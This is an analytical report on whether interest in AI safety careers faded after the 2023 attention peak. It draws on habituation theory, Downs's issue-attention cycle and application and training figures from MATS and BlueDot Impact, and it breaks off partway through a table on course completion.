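# Did interest in AI safety work fade after 2023? The evidence from applications, courses and hiring

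## What fading interest would look like in recruitment figures

AI safety is research and policy work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. Many newcomers enter the field through courses and fellowships, several of which publish how many people apply. In 2023 AI risk drew a burst of public attention. AI systems have improved a great deal since, and on one view people have grown used to the progress, so that each new jump in capability draws a weaker response than the one before. That could be true of newspaper readers without being true of the far smaller number of people who would change career over the issue, and recruitment figures are evidence about this smaller group.

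The attention peak began when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and lasted until about the end of 2023. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported the first signatories on March 29 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the count later reached 31,810. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety released a second letter, one sentence long, with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The letter ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed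 it, and Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

### Two ways for a response to fade

Psychologists call getting used to something habituation, and their description of it is fairly settled. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) defines it as a decline in response that results from repeated stimulation and not from tired senses or muscles, a definition the scoping review *Habituation to pain* reproduces. For example, a rat that startles at a sudden noise startles less as the noise repeats. Thompson and Spencer described nine regularities of habituation in 1966, which Florida State University's course handout *Characteristics of Habituation* condenses to a page. After researchers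 met in 2007 to review the list, *Habituation revisited* changed little of it and added a tenth regularity, on habituation that persists over the long term.

Several of the regularities of habituation matter for AI. The response falls toward a floor, which may or may not be zero, and recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while. The decline is faster or deeper when the stimulus is more frequent or weaker, and a very intense stimulus may produce no visible decline. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, reproduced the whole revised list of regularities with a computer model. In one of their simulations, repeating a stimulus soon after its first presentation produced a peak about half as high as the first.

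If the stimulus is a new jump in AI capability and the response is people applying to work on safety, these rules imply opposite effects. AI companies release models often, which should speed up habituation, but the models also get stronger, and people habituate slowly to a strong stimulus.

If applications jump after an AI system causes a serious accident, the jump alone does not show revival, or dishabituation, because it is a response to a new kind of event. Dishabituation has occurred only if the next ordinary model release draws a bigger response than the last release before the accident did.

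It also matters to exclude fatigue, which in recruitment would mean running out of likely applicants. Someone who applied in 2023, got in and now works in the field will not apply again in 2026, however alarming the next model is. If the people most easily moved applied first, later releases would bring in fewer applicants even if nobody had lost interest. Habituation also happens within an individual animal, whereas each year's applicants include new people. A student who first thought about AI risk in 2025 has had little chance to get used to it. In recruitment figures, habituation can therefore only mean that the whole population of possible applicants responds less to each new jump in AI capability.

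Concern can also fade without repetition. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in American domestic politics. At first, only some experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public, but people also believe that a solution is close. In the third stage, they gradually realize how much money a solution would take and that it would mean giving up arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. By then, a newer issue is usually drawing attention. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention for a long time, though interest occasionally revives.

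Downs argued that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has yet to discover, and that programs and agencies set up during the alarm almost always outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on the United States federal government. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the government founded, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted them by policy area and decade. In five areas (defense, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation), activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

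The choice of areas makes that figure look slightly better than it should. The five areas leave out housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but shows no such rise, with 16 events in the 1930s and about 16 per decade after the peak. They include education, although its busiest decade by the same count was the last one in the data. A test by decades is also too coarse to support precise conclusions about the three years after 2023.

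Polls on the environment, Downs's own example, are consistent with his argument about the aftermath. The Resources article *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed ten years of polling and found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers to open questions about the country's biggest problems, while support for environmental protection held up. Support for a cause can therefore last after the topic loses prominence. Critics reviewed by Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) think Downs still underestimated how much new institutions sustain attention.

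AI risk may not go through the cycle at all. Downs applied it only to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and are not exciting or no longer are. AI fits the second condition well, since many people profit from the systems that worry the signatories, but it fits the third badly because the companies keep producing new events. Peters and Hogwood made a similar exception for issues driven by outside events, such as energy crises and wars, since the public was unlikely to lose interest in the Second World War halfway through.

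### What each figure measures

Signing an open letter takes a minute, but entering the field takes months. People usually follow a route known as the talent pipeline, which leads from an introductory course to a mentored research program and then to a job, though many skip a stage. A newcomer might take an online course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches the basics of AI safety, then win a place at MATS, a fellowship in which experienced researchers supervise newcomers, and then join an AI company, a research nonprofit or a government institute.

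The number of applications reflects interest, since anyone can apply and the applicant does the work of applying. The number of places depends on how much money a program has and how many mentors it can find. A program with 100 places admits a cohort (the group that enters in one round) of 100 whether 500 or 5,000 people apply. If funders double its budget, the cohort can double even if no more people want to join.

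Headcount is the number of people who work in the field. Careful counts use full-time equivalents (FTE), so that two half-time researchers count as one. Headcount rises as long as more people join than leave, which makes it a poor guide to the latest year. A field that hired 200 people one year and 100 the next, and lost 20 each year, would have grown in both years even though its hiring halved. Conversion, the share of a program's alumni who later work on AI safety, depends on employers' budgets as well as on what the alumni want.

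Applications come closest to measuring interest, but the totals can mislead. Some programs count every form that someone started, while others count only those submitted. If a program offers 100 places and 2,500 people start the form but only 1,000 submit it, the acceptance rate is 4 percent by the first count and 10 percent by the second. Totals also include people who applied to the same program in an earlier round and so are not newly interested, and someone who applies to five programs is counted in all five totals. Because a summer round may suit students better than a winter one, it is safer to compare a summer round with the previous summer's than with the round just before it.

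### Three hypotheses about yearly applications

A hypothetical program received 300 applications in 2022 and 1,000 in 2023, and has since kept the same entry requirements and counted applications the same way.

If interest faded, the yearly figure drops after 2023, back toward 300. If interest held at a higher level, which is roughly what Downs would have expected, the figure may stay near 1,000 or slip below it, but it remains well above 300. If interest kept growing, the figure keeps rising past 1,000.

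Figures for 2024 are a weak test of any of these. Someone alarmed by GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 might take a course that autumn and apply for a research program a year later, so applications could peak after attention did. Government activity can also lag behind public concern, though over a much longer period. Peters and Hogwood compared organizational activity with opinion polls and found that it peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, and a decade later in four more. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of whether interest lasted.

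Figures from a single program can also be misleading. Its applications may fall because a rival program opened, or rise sharply because it began paying a stipend. The hypotheses are about the whole field, so judging them requires figures from several programs with different funders and entry requirements.

### How a total can rise while the response shrinks

Even a clear and steady rise would leave habituation open. Let B be the applications a program would get in a year with no new AI releases, n the number of major releases in the year, and r the extra applications that each release brings. The yearly total is then

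T = B + n × r

The habituation claim is only that r falls from one release to the next. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity r is the same for every release within a year.

| Year | Applications without any release (B) | Releases (n) | Extra applications per release (r) | Total (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 400 | 900 |
| 2 | 800 | 2 | 300 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 3 | 200 | 1,800 |
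| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 100 | 2,200 |

The total rises every year and ends at nearly two and a half times its starting value, while the response to a single release falls by three quarters. The last column alone is enough to reject the hypothesis that interest faded, at least if an application is a fair sign of interest, but it is not enough to reject habituation.

Growth in B keeps the total up here, and B can grow for many reasons, such as earlier applicants telling their friends or the program advertising more. B also includes people who worry about AI a great deal and would have applied without any particular release, so a rising B may reflect growing concern. If B had stayed at 500, the same responses would have produced totals of 900, 1,100, 1,100 and 900, which looks like interest that held for a while and then faded.

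A falling total can mislead in the opposite direction. If there is one release a year and each brings in 400 applicants, but B drops from 500 to 100 because the program has moved to a more expensive city, the total falls from 900 to 500 without any habituation.

To separate r from B, an analyst would need application counts for the weeks before and after each release, which yearly totals don't provide. The releases would also need to be far enough apart for the numbers to settle in between.

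## MATS: applications from 2022 to 2026

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, appears to have the longest public series of application figures of any AI safety program. The series covers eight rounds between summer 2022 and summer 2026, with no figures for winter 2022–23.

Fellows work full time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks, most in Berkeley and some in London. They meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. MATS pays a stipend and covers housing, and fellows who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Applicants must be 18 by the start date but need no previous experience in AI safety, according to MATS.

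Applicants for the autumn 2026 round began with a general application, which MATS expected to take one to two hours, and picked one or more tracks (broad research areas such as theory or policy). Those who passed a first evaluation then applied to streams within a track, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Depending on the stream, they also had coding tests, work tests or interviews.

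In the early rounds of MATS, then called SERI MATS, people applied directly to mentors. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, the call for winter 2022–23, warned that some mentors' questions could be "quite hard" and suggested that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones.

### Eight rounds of applications

MATS began with a pilot that had no open applications. Ryan Kidd, now its co-executive director, says he was one of about five participants, all nominated from an introductory course. He described the pilot in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast published shortly before the January 2026 deadline. Open applications began with summer 2022, when the program had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. MATS reports a 33 percent acceptance rate for that round, so about 94 people applied if nearly everyone it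 accepted took part.

Applications for summer 2023 opened in April, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reported 461 applicants. MATS accepted 69 of them, about 15 percent, for a month of online training, and 60 went on to do research under 15 mentors. MATS had also advertised more widely than before, including on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, written while applications were still open, reported no massive influx from these sources. For the following winter, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reported 429 applicants and 63 scholars, again an acceptance rate of 15 percent.

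The later figures need more caution. They come from an analysis of how MATS (2026) selects its fellows, which is dated May 10, 2026, names no author, and is hosted on a general-purpose web host instead of MATS's own site. It is very likely an internal working document, because it draws on application records and mentors' evaluations that outsiders would not normally have, and it ends with recommendations for the autumn 2026 round. It describes one data fault as "saved to project memory", which suggests that somebody produced the analysis with an AI assistant. Its written conclusions contradict its own tables in several places, so the tables are better evidence than the text.

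Outside figures also support the tables. Kidd's slides, *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, give 1,221 applications for summer 2024. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, a page of MATS's analysis, gives 1,184 completed applications for the same cohort. The difference of 37 is about what one would expect if a few people left the form unfinished or applied twice.

| Round | Applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
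|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 94 (implied) | |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | roughly fivefold |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | +157% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | +105% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

MATS applications fell by 7 percent from summer 2023 to the following winter, by 26 percent between the same seasons a year later, and by 11 percent the year after that. Each time, the next summer round drew more applications than any earlier round. Any of these falls could have been mistaken for fading interest in AI safety, especially the first, which came just as the attention peak was ending. MATS also cut its stipend for the winter 2023–24 round from $40 an hour to $30, which may have put a few people off.

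Applications rose every time compared with the same season a year earlier, but by very different amounts. One obvious partial explanation for the largest rise, from summer 2023 to summer 2024, is that MATS added mentors. It had 15 in summer 2023, and *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, counts 40. There were about 31 applicants per mentor in 2023 and 30 in 2024. Someone who wants to study a particular problem may not apply until a mentor offers it, so new mentors can bring in new applicants even if nobody has become more worried about AI. The growth in applications could also have attracted mentors, since researchers may be more willing to mentor for a program with many good applicants.

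The ratio fell to about 26 applicants per mentor by summer 2025, when there were 57 mentors, and to about 22 by summer 2026, when there were roughly 100 mentors. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that interest weakened. Mentors take only a few fellows each, and a program can add mentors faster than it attracts applicants.

MATS also moved its application deadlines. It extended the summer 2024 deadline by two weeks, from March 24 to April 7, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. First-stage applications closed on April 18 for summer 2025 (*Apply to MATS 8.0*) and on January 18 for summer 2026 (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*). The last rise in the table, 52 percent, therefore took nine months rather than twelve. At a steady rate, that would be about 75 percent in a year.

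### Whether the totals count the same thing

The 461 people who applied in summer 2023 had to do much more work than the 2,210 who applied in summer 2026. One mentor asked applicants to spend two to four hours writing questions that AI models would probably answer in a friendly but incorrect way, and another two to four hours testing models on them. Another mentor wanted about ten hours of work on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Rocket and colleagues accepted that the difficulty discouraged some promising people.

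The 2026 total counts everyone who completed at least the first stage. Some of them would surely have given up at a ten-hour research task, so the nearly fivefold rise between the two summers overstates the growth in people willing to do as much work as the 2023 application required.

The closest match to a 2023 application is the third stage of the 2026 process, in which people apply to particular mentors. It had 804 entrants, 74 percent more than the 461 in 2023. This understates the growth, because MATS had already removed most applicants by then and many of them would have continued if they could. On a comparable count, growth between the two summers should be between 74 and 379 percent. Even 74 percent is a large increase over 2023, the year attention peaked.

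The data for the last two summers have a less visible problem. MATS has reported accepting 4.3 percent of first-stage applicants for summer 2025, and about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. It had 98 fellows that summer, so the two rates imply roughly 2,280 first-stage applicants and 1,400 who finished. The analysis's figure of 1,454 is close to the second number, so it seems to include only people who completed every stage.

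The figure of 2,210 for summer 2026, however, includes people whom MATS rejected at the first stage, before they could complete the rest. First-stage applications fell by about 3 percent, from 2,280 to 2,210. The table's 52 percent is therefore close to the most that applications can have grown in that year, and the real growth may have been near zero.

The 2,280 is a rough estimate based on a rounded percentage and the number of fellows. Some people presumably turned down an offer, which would make the true figure higher. Kidd called the first form an "intake form" in The Cognitive Revolution's interview, so it may also have been quicker to fill in than the 2026 one, and people are more willing to fill in a short form.

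The comparison over two years is firmer. Applications rose 81 percent, from 1,221 in summer 2024 to 2,210 in summer 2026. It hardly matters whether the analysis counted all applications or only completed ones in summer 2024, because 1,184 of the 1,221 were completed. Most of the rise may have come in the first of those two years, although the table shows a rise of only 23 percent for that year. The call for the round after summer 2024, *Apply to MATS 7.0*, set a deadline for "first-stage applications". If the second stage was new that winter, it may account for part of the 26 percent fall.

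Duplicates matter much less. The analysis found seven people with two entries each in summer 2026, and at most 24 in any earlier round. The summer 2026 duplicates are why some of its pages start from 2,203 applicants.

### Is 1.8 times a year right?

In late 2025 Kidd said that applications from would-be fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of researchers taking up work in the field was growing by a factor of 1.25. He didn't give the period or say how he counted. His number for applications fits the table's totals over some periods but not others.

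| Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 to summer 2026 | about 2.2 times |
| Summer 2023 to summer 2025 | 1.78 times |
| Winter 2023–24 to winter 2026 | 1.74 times |
| Summer 2023 to summer 2026 | 1.69 times |
| Summer 2024 to summer 2026 | 1.37 times |

Applications grew at almost exactly Kidd's rate from summer 2023 to summer 2025, the latest summer round when he wrote. But most of that growth came between 2023 and 2024, and starting from summer 2024 instead brings the rate below 1.4. If applications had grown 1.8 times a year from summer 2024, there would have been about 3,800 in summer 2026.

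Percentage growth has thus been slower since 2024 than before. A program that starts with about a hundred applicants can double easily, and the early figures also include the move from a hard application to an easier one. The table shows 723 more applicants in summer 2024 than the summer before, 270 more the next summer, and 756 more the summer after that. If the 2025 figure does leave out people who didn't finish applying, the split between the last two increases would be quite different, but they would still total about a thousand.

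### How many applicants were new

Repeat applications inflate all these totals, but the extent is known only for summer 2026, because that round's form asked applicants whether they had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 people answered yes, 1,633 answered no, and three left the question blank, so returning applicants made up about 26 percent of the pool. These answers are self-reported, but applicants had little reason to lie.

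The 1,633 first-time applicants in 2026 outnumber all applicants in summer 2025, including repeat applicants, by 12 percent. Summer 2024 is a safer baseline because it is uncertain what the 2025 figure counts, and they outnumber all applicants from that summer by 38 percent.

The number of newcomers probably rose by more than 38 percent, since some applicants in summer 2024 must have been returning too. If returning applicants also made up 26 percent of the total then, there were about 880 newcomers that summer, and the number rose by 86 percent. Their share was probably lower, because far fewer people had ever applied by then, so the rise was likely between 38 and 86 percent.

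About three quarters of applicants in 2026 were still new to MATS, which suggests that the program had not run out of likely applicants. If most of the people who could be persuaded to apply had done so by 2024, newcomers should have become scarce by 2026, and repeat applicants should have made up a growing share of the total. Some of the newcomers may have applied to other AI safety programs earlier, so not all of them were necessarily new to the field.

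Mentors ranked 15.2 percent of returning applicants as candidates they wanted, against 6.2 percent of newcomers. Returning applicants made up a quarter of the pool but 46 percent of the ranked candidates. The analysis plays down the difference in the final stage, but among people who reached that stage in the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, mentors still ranked 25.9 percent of returning applicants and 14.6 percent of newcomers. Many strong candidates in 2026 had therefore already been interested in an earlier round, so the number of fellows is a delayed measure of new interest.

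### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving each stream to review its own. The following counts come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, with duplicates removed.

| Step | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% |
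| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview, or otherwise considered by a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

At the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation. A large language model then screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It removed only 212 people, so most applications were at least passable, though the standard may have been low. MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write their applications unless a particular test allows it.

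The second stage removed 1,187 people, the most of any stage. A language model scored applicants' materials against set criteria. In the empirical track, MATS combined the scores into one number, with research skills counting for half, technical skills for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. Research experience counted for less if it was only loosely related to the streams the applicant wanted to join.

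Those who remained chose their streams, and each stream drew up a ranked list. The 63 people who were ranked but received no offer went on a waiting list. Nearly two thirds of all applicants had dropped out before the streams reviewed them.

Most applicants wanted to do technical work. The empirical track had 1,683 applicants, theory 687, policy and strategy 445, technical governance 373 and compute infrastructure 277. These add up to more than the total because people could choose several tracks. The empirical track alone had more than three times as many applicants in 2026 as the whole program had in summer 2023, when MATS focused on technical research. This suggests that the growth did not come mainly from people interested in policy, although MATS began to take on governance mentors in 2024.

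MATS's published acceptance rate fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 15 percent in 2023 and 5.7 percent in 2026. Much of the last drop comes from a change in what counts as an application. Of the 804 people who got as far as applying to particular mentors, 15.7 percent received offers, almost the same rate as in 2023. MATS chose how many people reached that stage, so the similar rate reflects how many applications its mentors could handle more than how hard it was to get in.

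### Places grew more slowly than applications

Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of fellows grew from 60 to about 120, an average of 26 percent a year, while applications rose nearly fivefold, an average of 69 percent a year. From summer 2025 to summer 2026, the number of fellows grew by about 22 percent.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had doubled every year of its history. The summer cohort grew more slowly, from 31 to about 120 in four years, or about 40% a year. He was talking about teams that were hiring quickly, so he may have meant staff or budget.

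In 2023 MATS couldn't pay for as many scholars as its mentors wanted. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the lower stipend of winter 2023–24 made room for about 18 more. Former fellows had told MATS that on average they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour, and 35 percent would have done it for nothing. But people who found the pay too low would not have become fellows, so the survey can't show how much money matters to applicants in general.

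By 2025 MATS was also turning away many researchers who offered to mentor. It received 60 mentor applications for summer 2024 and 115 for summer 2025. It accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27 percent of those who applied for winter 2026. Because MATS had more applicants and prospective mentors than it accepted, the number of fellows would hardly change if interest fell by a third.

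### Applicants' education

The analysis also gives applicants' education level for each round. Its text describes a slow shift toward applicants with fewer formal qualifications, with the bachelor's share growing and the doctoral share shrinking modestly, but its table shows the opposite for most of the period.

| Round | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% |
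| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% |
| Winter 2026 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% |
| Summer 2026 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% |

The bachelor's share fell from 44 to 35 percent over the first four rounds, while the doctoral share rose from 20 to 28 percent. The doctoral share drops only in the final row, for summer 2026, but the figures in that row add up to 75 percent because a quarter of applicants have no recorded level. The other rows add up to between 98 and 101 percent, which rounding and a few missing answers can explain. The doctoral share for summer 2026 could be anywhere from 8 to 33 percent, depending on how many of the unrecorded applicants were doctoral, and that is too wide a range to judge a trend.

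The shares for the two earlier summers imply that about 520 applicants were at the bachelor's level in both summer 2024 and summer 2025. Between those summers, the number at master's level rose from about 380 to 480, and the number at doctoral level from about 240 to 390. Almost all of the recorded growth therefore came from people with more training. These people tend to have other good options, so a rise among them is somewhat better evidence of serious interest than the same rise among new graduates. The rise could also mean that they were more likely than others to finish a long application.

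### A third round each year

In 2026 MATS added an autumn round, bringing the total to three a year instead of two. Applications for it ran from May 12 to June 7, and the program began on September 28. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists the mentors and streams, including new tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organizations, but doesn't give the number of applicants. The selection analysis, dated two days before applications opened, predicted at least as many applicants as in summer 2026.

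Autumn 2026 has no earlier autumn round to compare it with. People who would have waited for summer or winter can also apply in autumn instead, so the other rounds may shrink while the yearly total grows. From 2026 on, comparing whole years may be more informative than comparing seasons, as long as repeat applicants are counted only once, since rejected candidates can now apply three times a year.

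The next winter round is somewhat less comparable with earlier ones. Applications closed on September 6, 2026, only three months after those for autumn, and MATS had raised the monthly stipend from $5,000. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* gives the new figure as $6,400. Better pay could push the number of applicants above the 1,296 of winter 2026, but the total could also fall because some people may have already applied in June.

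## BlueDot Impact and other introductory courses

Most people who apply to MATS already know they want to work on AI safety, and they have to pick a track and usually a mentor. Introductory courses reach people earlier. Participants read about what AI systems can do, how they might cause serious harm and what might prevent it, then discuss the readings in small online groups. *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!*, a call for applicants to more advanced nine-day camps in 2026, gives a BlueDot or university course as an example of the first step the organisers look for.

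An introductory course is a better measure of early interest than a selective fellowship, because applicants don't need research skills or a mentor who shares their interests, and they can keep their jobs. It still takes enough work that someone only mildly curious would probably watch a video instead. For each of the six sessions described in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, participants do two to three hours of reading and writing, then join around eight others for a two-hour video discussion.

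### From reading groups to five-day courses

BlueDot grew out of reading groups that students and others started at Cambridge in 2021. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a curriculum, and the organizers opened an online course to the public that summer. They expected about 50 applications and received about 260. Around 150 people took part, with 25 facilitators leading discussions, according to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*. The team ran a larger round in early 2022 and founded BlueDot that August. *Announcing BlueDot Impact* explains that they wanted an organization that could focus only on courses.

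The February 2023 alignment course taught participants how researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It lasted eight weeks, followed by a four-week project. BlueDot Impact's *Case for Support*, a fundraising document from June 2024, describes the same format. In its summary of 2023, BlueDot Impact gave a figure of about five hours a week, which comes to about 60 hours over the full 12 weeks.

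BlueDot introduced much shorter courses in late 2024. *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, published under AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot's brand name for its AI courses, offered the alignment course from Monday to Friday, with applications closing the Thursday before. By March 2025 BlueDot also ran a five-day introduction to transformative AI nearly every week.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than earlier ones at coding, mathematics and general reasoning. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, written in 2025, says that o3 surprised even experts and that the team became convinced its courses no longer covered enough. The team interviewed more than 50 experts and planned new courses, with the first due in late 2025. One organization's reaction is weak evidence about the whole field, but here a jump in capability drew a large response two years after ChatGPT.

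Most people now start with the course described in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which covers how artificial general intelligence might develop and what could make it go well. It takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks, and the technical course takes 30. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* gives the length of the governance course as around 40 hours, up from 25 in an earlier version. A starter course takes about two hours, and people take it alone and without applying.

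### How many people BlueDot has trained

BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 people trained for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and over 10,000 for 2026. The last number is a running total, since it matches the total at the top of the page. The 900 is almost certainly for 2023 alone, because the *Case for Support* gives 800 for that year. The difference may be the 100 people who took a pilot course on pandemics in 2023. It is unclear whether the 3,500 is a running total or the number for 2024 alone.

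BlueDot has published other running totals. For example, *Announcing incubator week v2* reported in autumn 2025 that BlueDot had trained over 5,000 people.

| Date | Total trained | Where BlueDot gave it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2,000 | *Case for Support* |
| 2025, before the new courses | about 5,000 | *Course portfolio vision* |
| Autumn 2025 | over 5,000 | *Announcing incubator week v2* |
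| March 2026 | over 6,000 | BlueDot Impact home page |
| April 2026 | over 7,000 | BlueDot Impact profile on a job site |
| November 2026 | over 10,000 | BlueDot Impact home page |

In its summary of 2023, BlueDot already claimed over 2,000 graduates, over 700 more than the sum of the 400 and 900 in its history. The 2021 participants would account for only a small part of the difference. BlueDot may have published the summary partway through 2024 and included that year's first participants, which would fit the total for June.

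The yearly additions depend on how the 3,500 figure is interpreted. The estimates below are based on an assumed total of about 5,500 at the end of 2025, which is between the autumn and March figures.

| Year | People added if 3,500 is a running total | People added if 3,500 is for 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | 400 |
| 2023 | 900 | 900 |
| 2024 | 2,200 | 3,500 |
| 2025 | about 2,000 | about 700 |
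| 2026, to November | about 4,500 | about 4,500 |

The 3,500 figure is more likely a running total. If BlueDot had trained 3,500 people in 2024 alone, about 700 would have trained before June and 2,800 after. *Why not just send people to BlueDot*, an essay by an organizer of local AI safety groups, also puts the number for 2024 at about 2,500, which is closer to 2,200 than to 3,500.

Either way, BlueDot trained more than twice as many people in 2024 as in 2023, but no more in 2025 than in 2024. In June 2024 it forecast that it would train about 5,000 people in 2025, and it later set a stretch goal of 10,000. Taken alone, the 2025 total could look like a sign that interest faded that year.

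The low figure for 2025 probably doesn't reflect a drop in interest. BlueDot ended its five-day alignment course in February 2025 and spent much of the year preparing new courses, so it had fewer places to offer. Its published totals are also updated late. One of its descriptions of itself still gives "over 5,000" participants and $35 million raised, less than half of the current $71 million. The jump from over 6,000 to over 7,000 within four weeks in spring 2026 looks more like a late update than a thousand new participants, so some of the people in the 2026 row may belong in 2025.

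Averaging 2025 and 2026 reduces this problem. If 3,500 is a running total, BlueDot trained about 3,400 people a year from the start of 2025 to November 2026, roughly 50 percent more than in 2024. If 3,500 covers 2024 alone, the average is about 2,700 a year, roughly a quarter less than in 2024 but still three times the number for 2023.

### Allowing for shorter courses and biosecurity

Someone who took BlueDot's course in 2023 signed up for twice as many hours as someone who takes a 30-hour course today. Multiplying the number of people by course length gives a rough measure of the study time they signed up for. BlueDot's totals also include biosecurity courses, which have little to do with interest in AI, and BlueDot doesn't give their share. The lower half of the table assumes that a third of the people trained in 2026 took biosecurity courses. In 2023 the share was about a ninth.

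| | 2023 | 2026, to November | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people trained | 900 | about 4,500 | 5 times |
| Their study hours | 54,000 | 113,000 to 180,000 | 2.1 to 3.3 times |
| People on AI courses | 800 | about 3,000 | 3.8 times |
| Their study hours | 48,000 | 75,000 to 120,000 | 1.6 to 2.5 times |

So growth remains, but it is much smaller than the growth in the number of people. Using the average of 2025 and 2026 (about 3,400 people a year) lowers the last row to between 1.2 and 1.9 times. The low end is close to no growth, but it assumes that every course is as short as the shortest one.

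BlueDot could also be counting some people more than once. It recommends that newcomers take AGI Strategy and then specialize, so one person could take three courses in a year. BlueDot describes its totals as people, but if they are course places and each person took one and a half courses on average, the 3,000 in the table would be 2,000 people. That is still two and a half times the number for 2023. The short starter course probably doesn't inflate the totals, because BlueDot says that over 10,000 people have taken its cohort-based courses, which have discussion groups.

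### More applicants than places

The number of people trained mainly reflects how many BlueDot can teach. Jones (2024) wrote in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the number of facilitators had usually limited the number of places. BlueDot then made room for more people by hiring teaching fellows, who each led 5 to 10 discussion groups. A lower cost per student, which BlueDot expected to fall from £1,200 in 2023 to £550 in 2024, also made room for more people.

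BlueDot has published only scattered figures for applications. It received 450 for the early 2022 alignment course and offered places to 342 people, or 76 percent. By March 2025, according to the essay on local groups, the acceptance rate was 28 percent for the 12-week alignment course, 47 percent for governance and between 60 and 70 percent for the five-day introduction. At a rate of 28 percent, BlueDot would have needed about 1,200 applications to offer as many places as in 2022. But it may also have become stricter, so this is only a rough indication that demand for the long course grew.

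In autumn 2025 BlueDot reported over 2,000 applications so far for its AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety courses. That is more than four times the number for early 2022, although the total covers two shorter courses and probably several rounds. Some applicants had presumably applied before. According to the essay, a BlueDot employee said the organization often rejects people several times and accepts them on their third or fourth application.

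Advertising also makes applications harder to interpret. At the start of 2023 BlueDot relied entirely on word of mouth, but by 2024 it was paying for advertising. In the March 2024 round it accepted only 14 percent of applicants from LinkedIn advertisements, the lowest rate for any source, and a third of those it accepted dropped out. For the next round, it spent about £76 on LinkedIn for each application and £228 for each person accepted, according to Jones's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024).

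However, about 51 percent of the March 2024 applications, and 60 percent of the people accepted, came through a recommendation rather than advertising. Word of mouth can spread without a new model release.

Jones also found that Google traffic to BlueDot's website had been very stable for about a year before the team improved the site in early 2024. That year included the release of GPT-4 and both open letters, so the attention peak seems to have brought BlueDot few extra visitors through search. The old site may just have been hard to find. After the changes, it appeared in search results about 16 times as often, and clicks rose by 174 percent.

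### How many people finish

When BlueDot followed up with its 2022 participants, it counted everyone it had offered a place as an alumnus, so its later totals may also include people who dropped out. About 17 percent of participants dropped out in March 2024.

| Alignment course | Submitted a project | Attended session 8 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 17% | |
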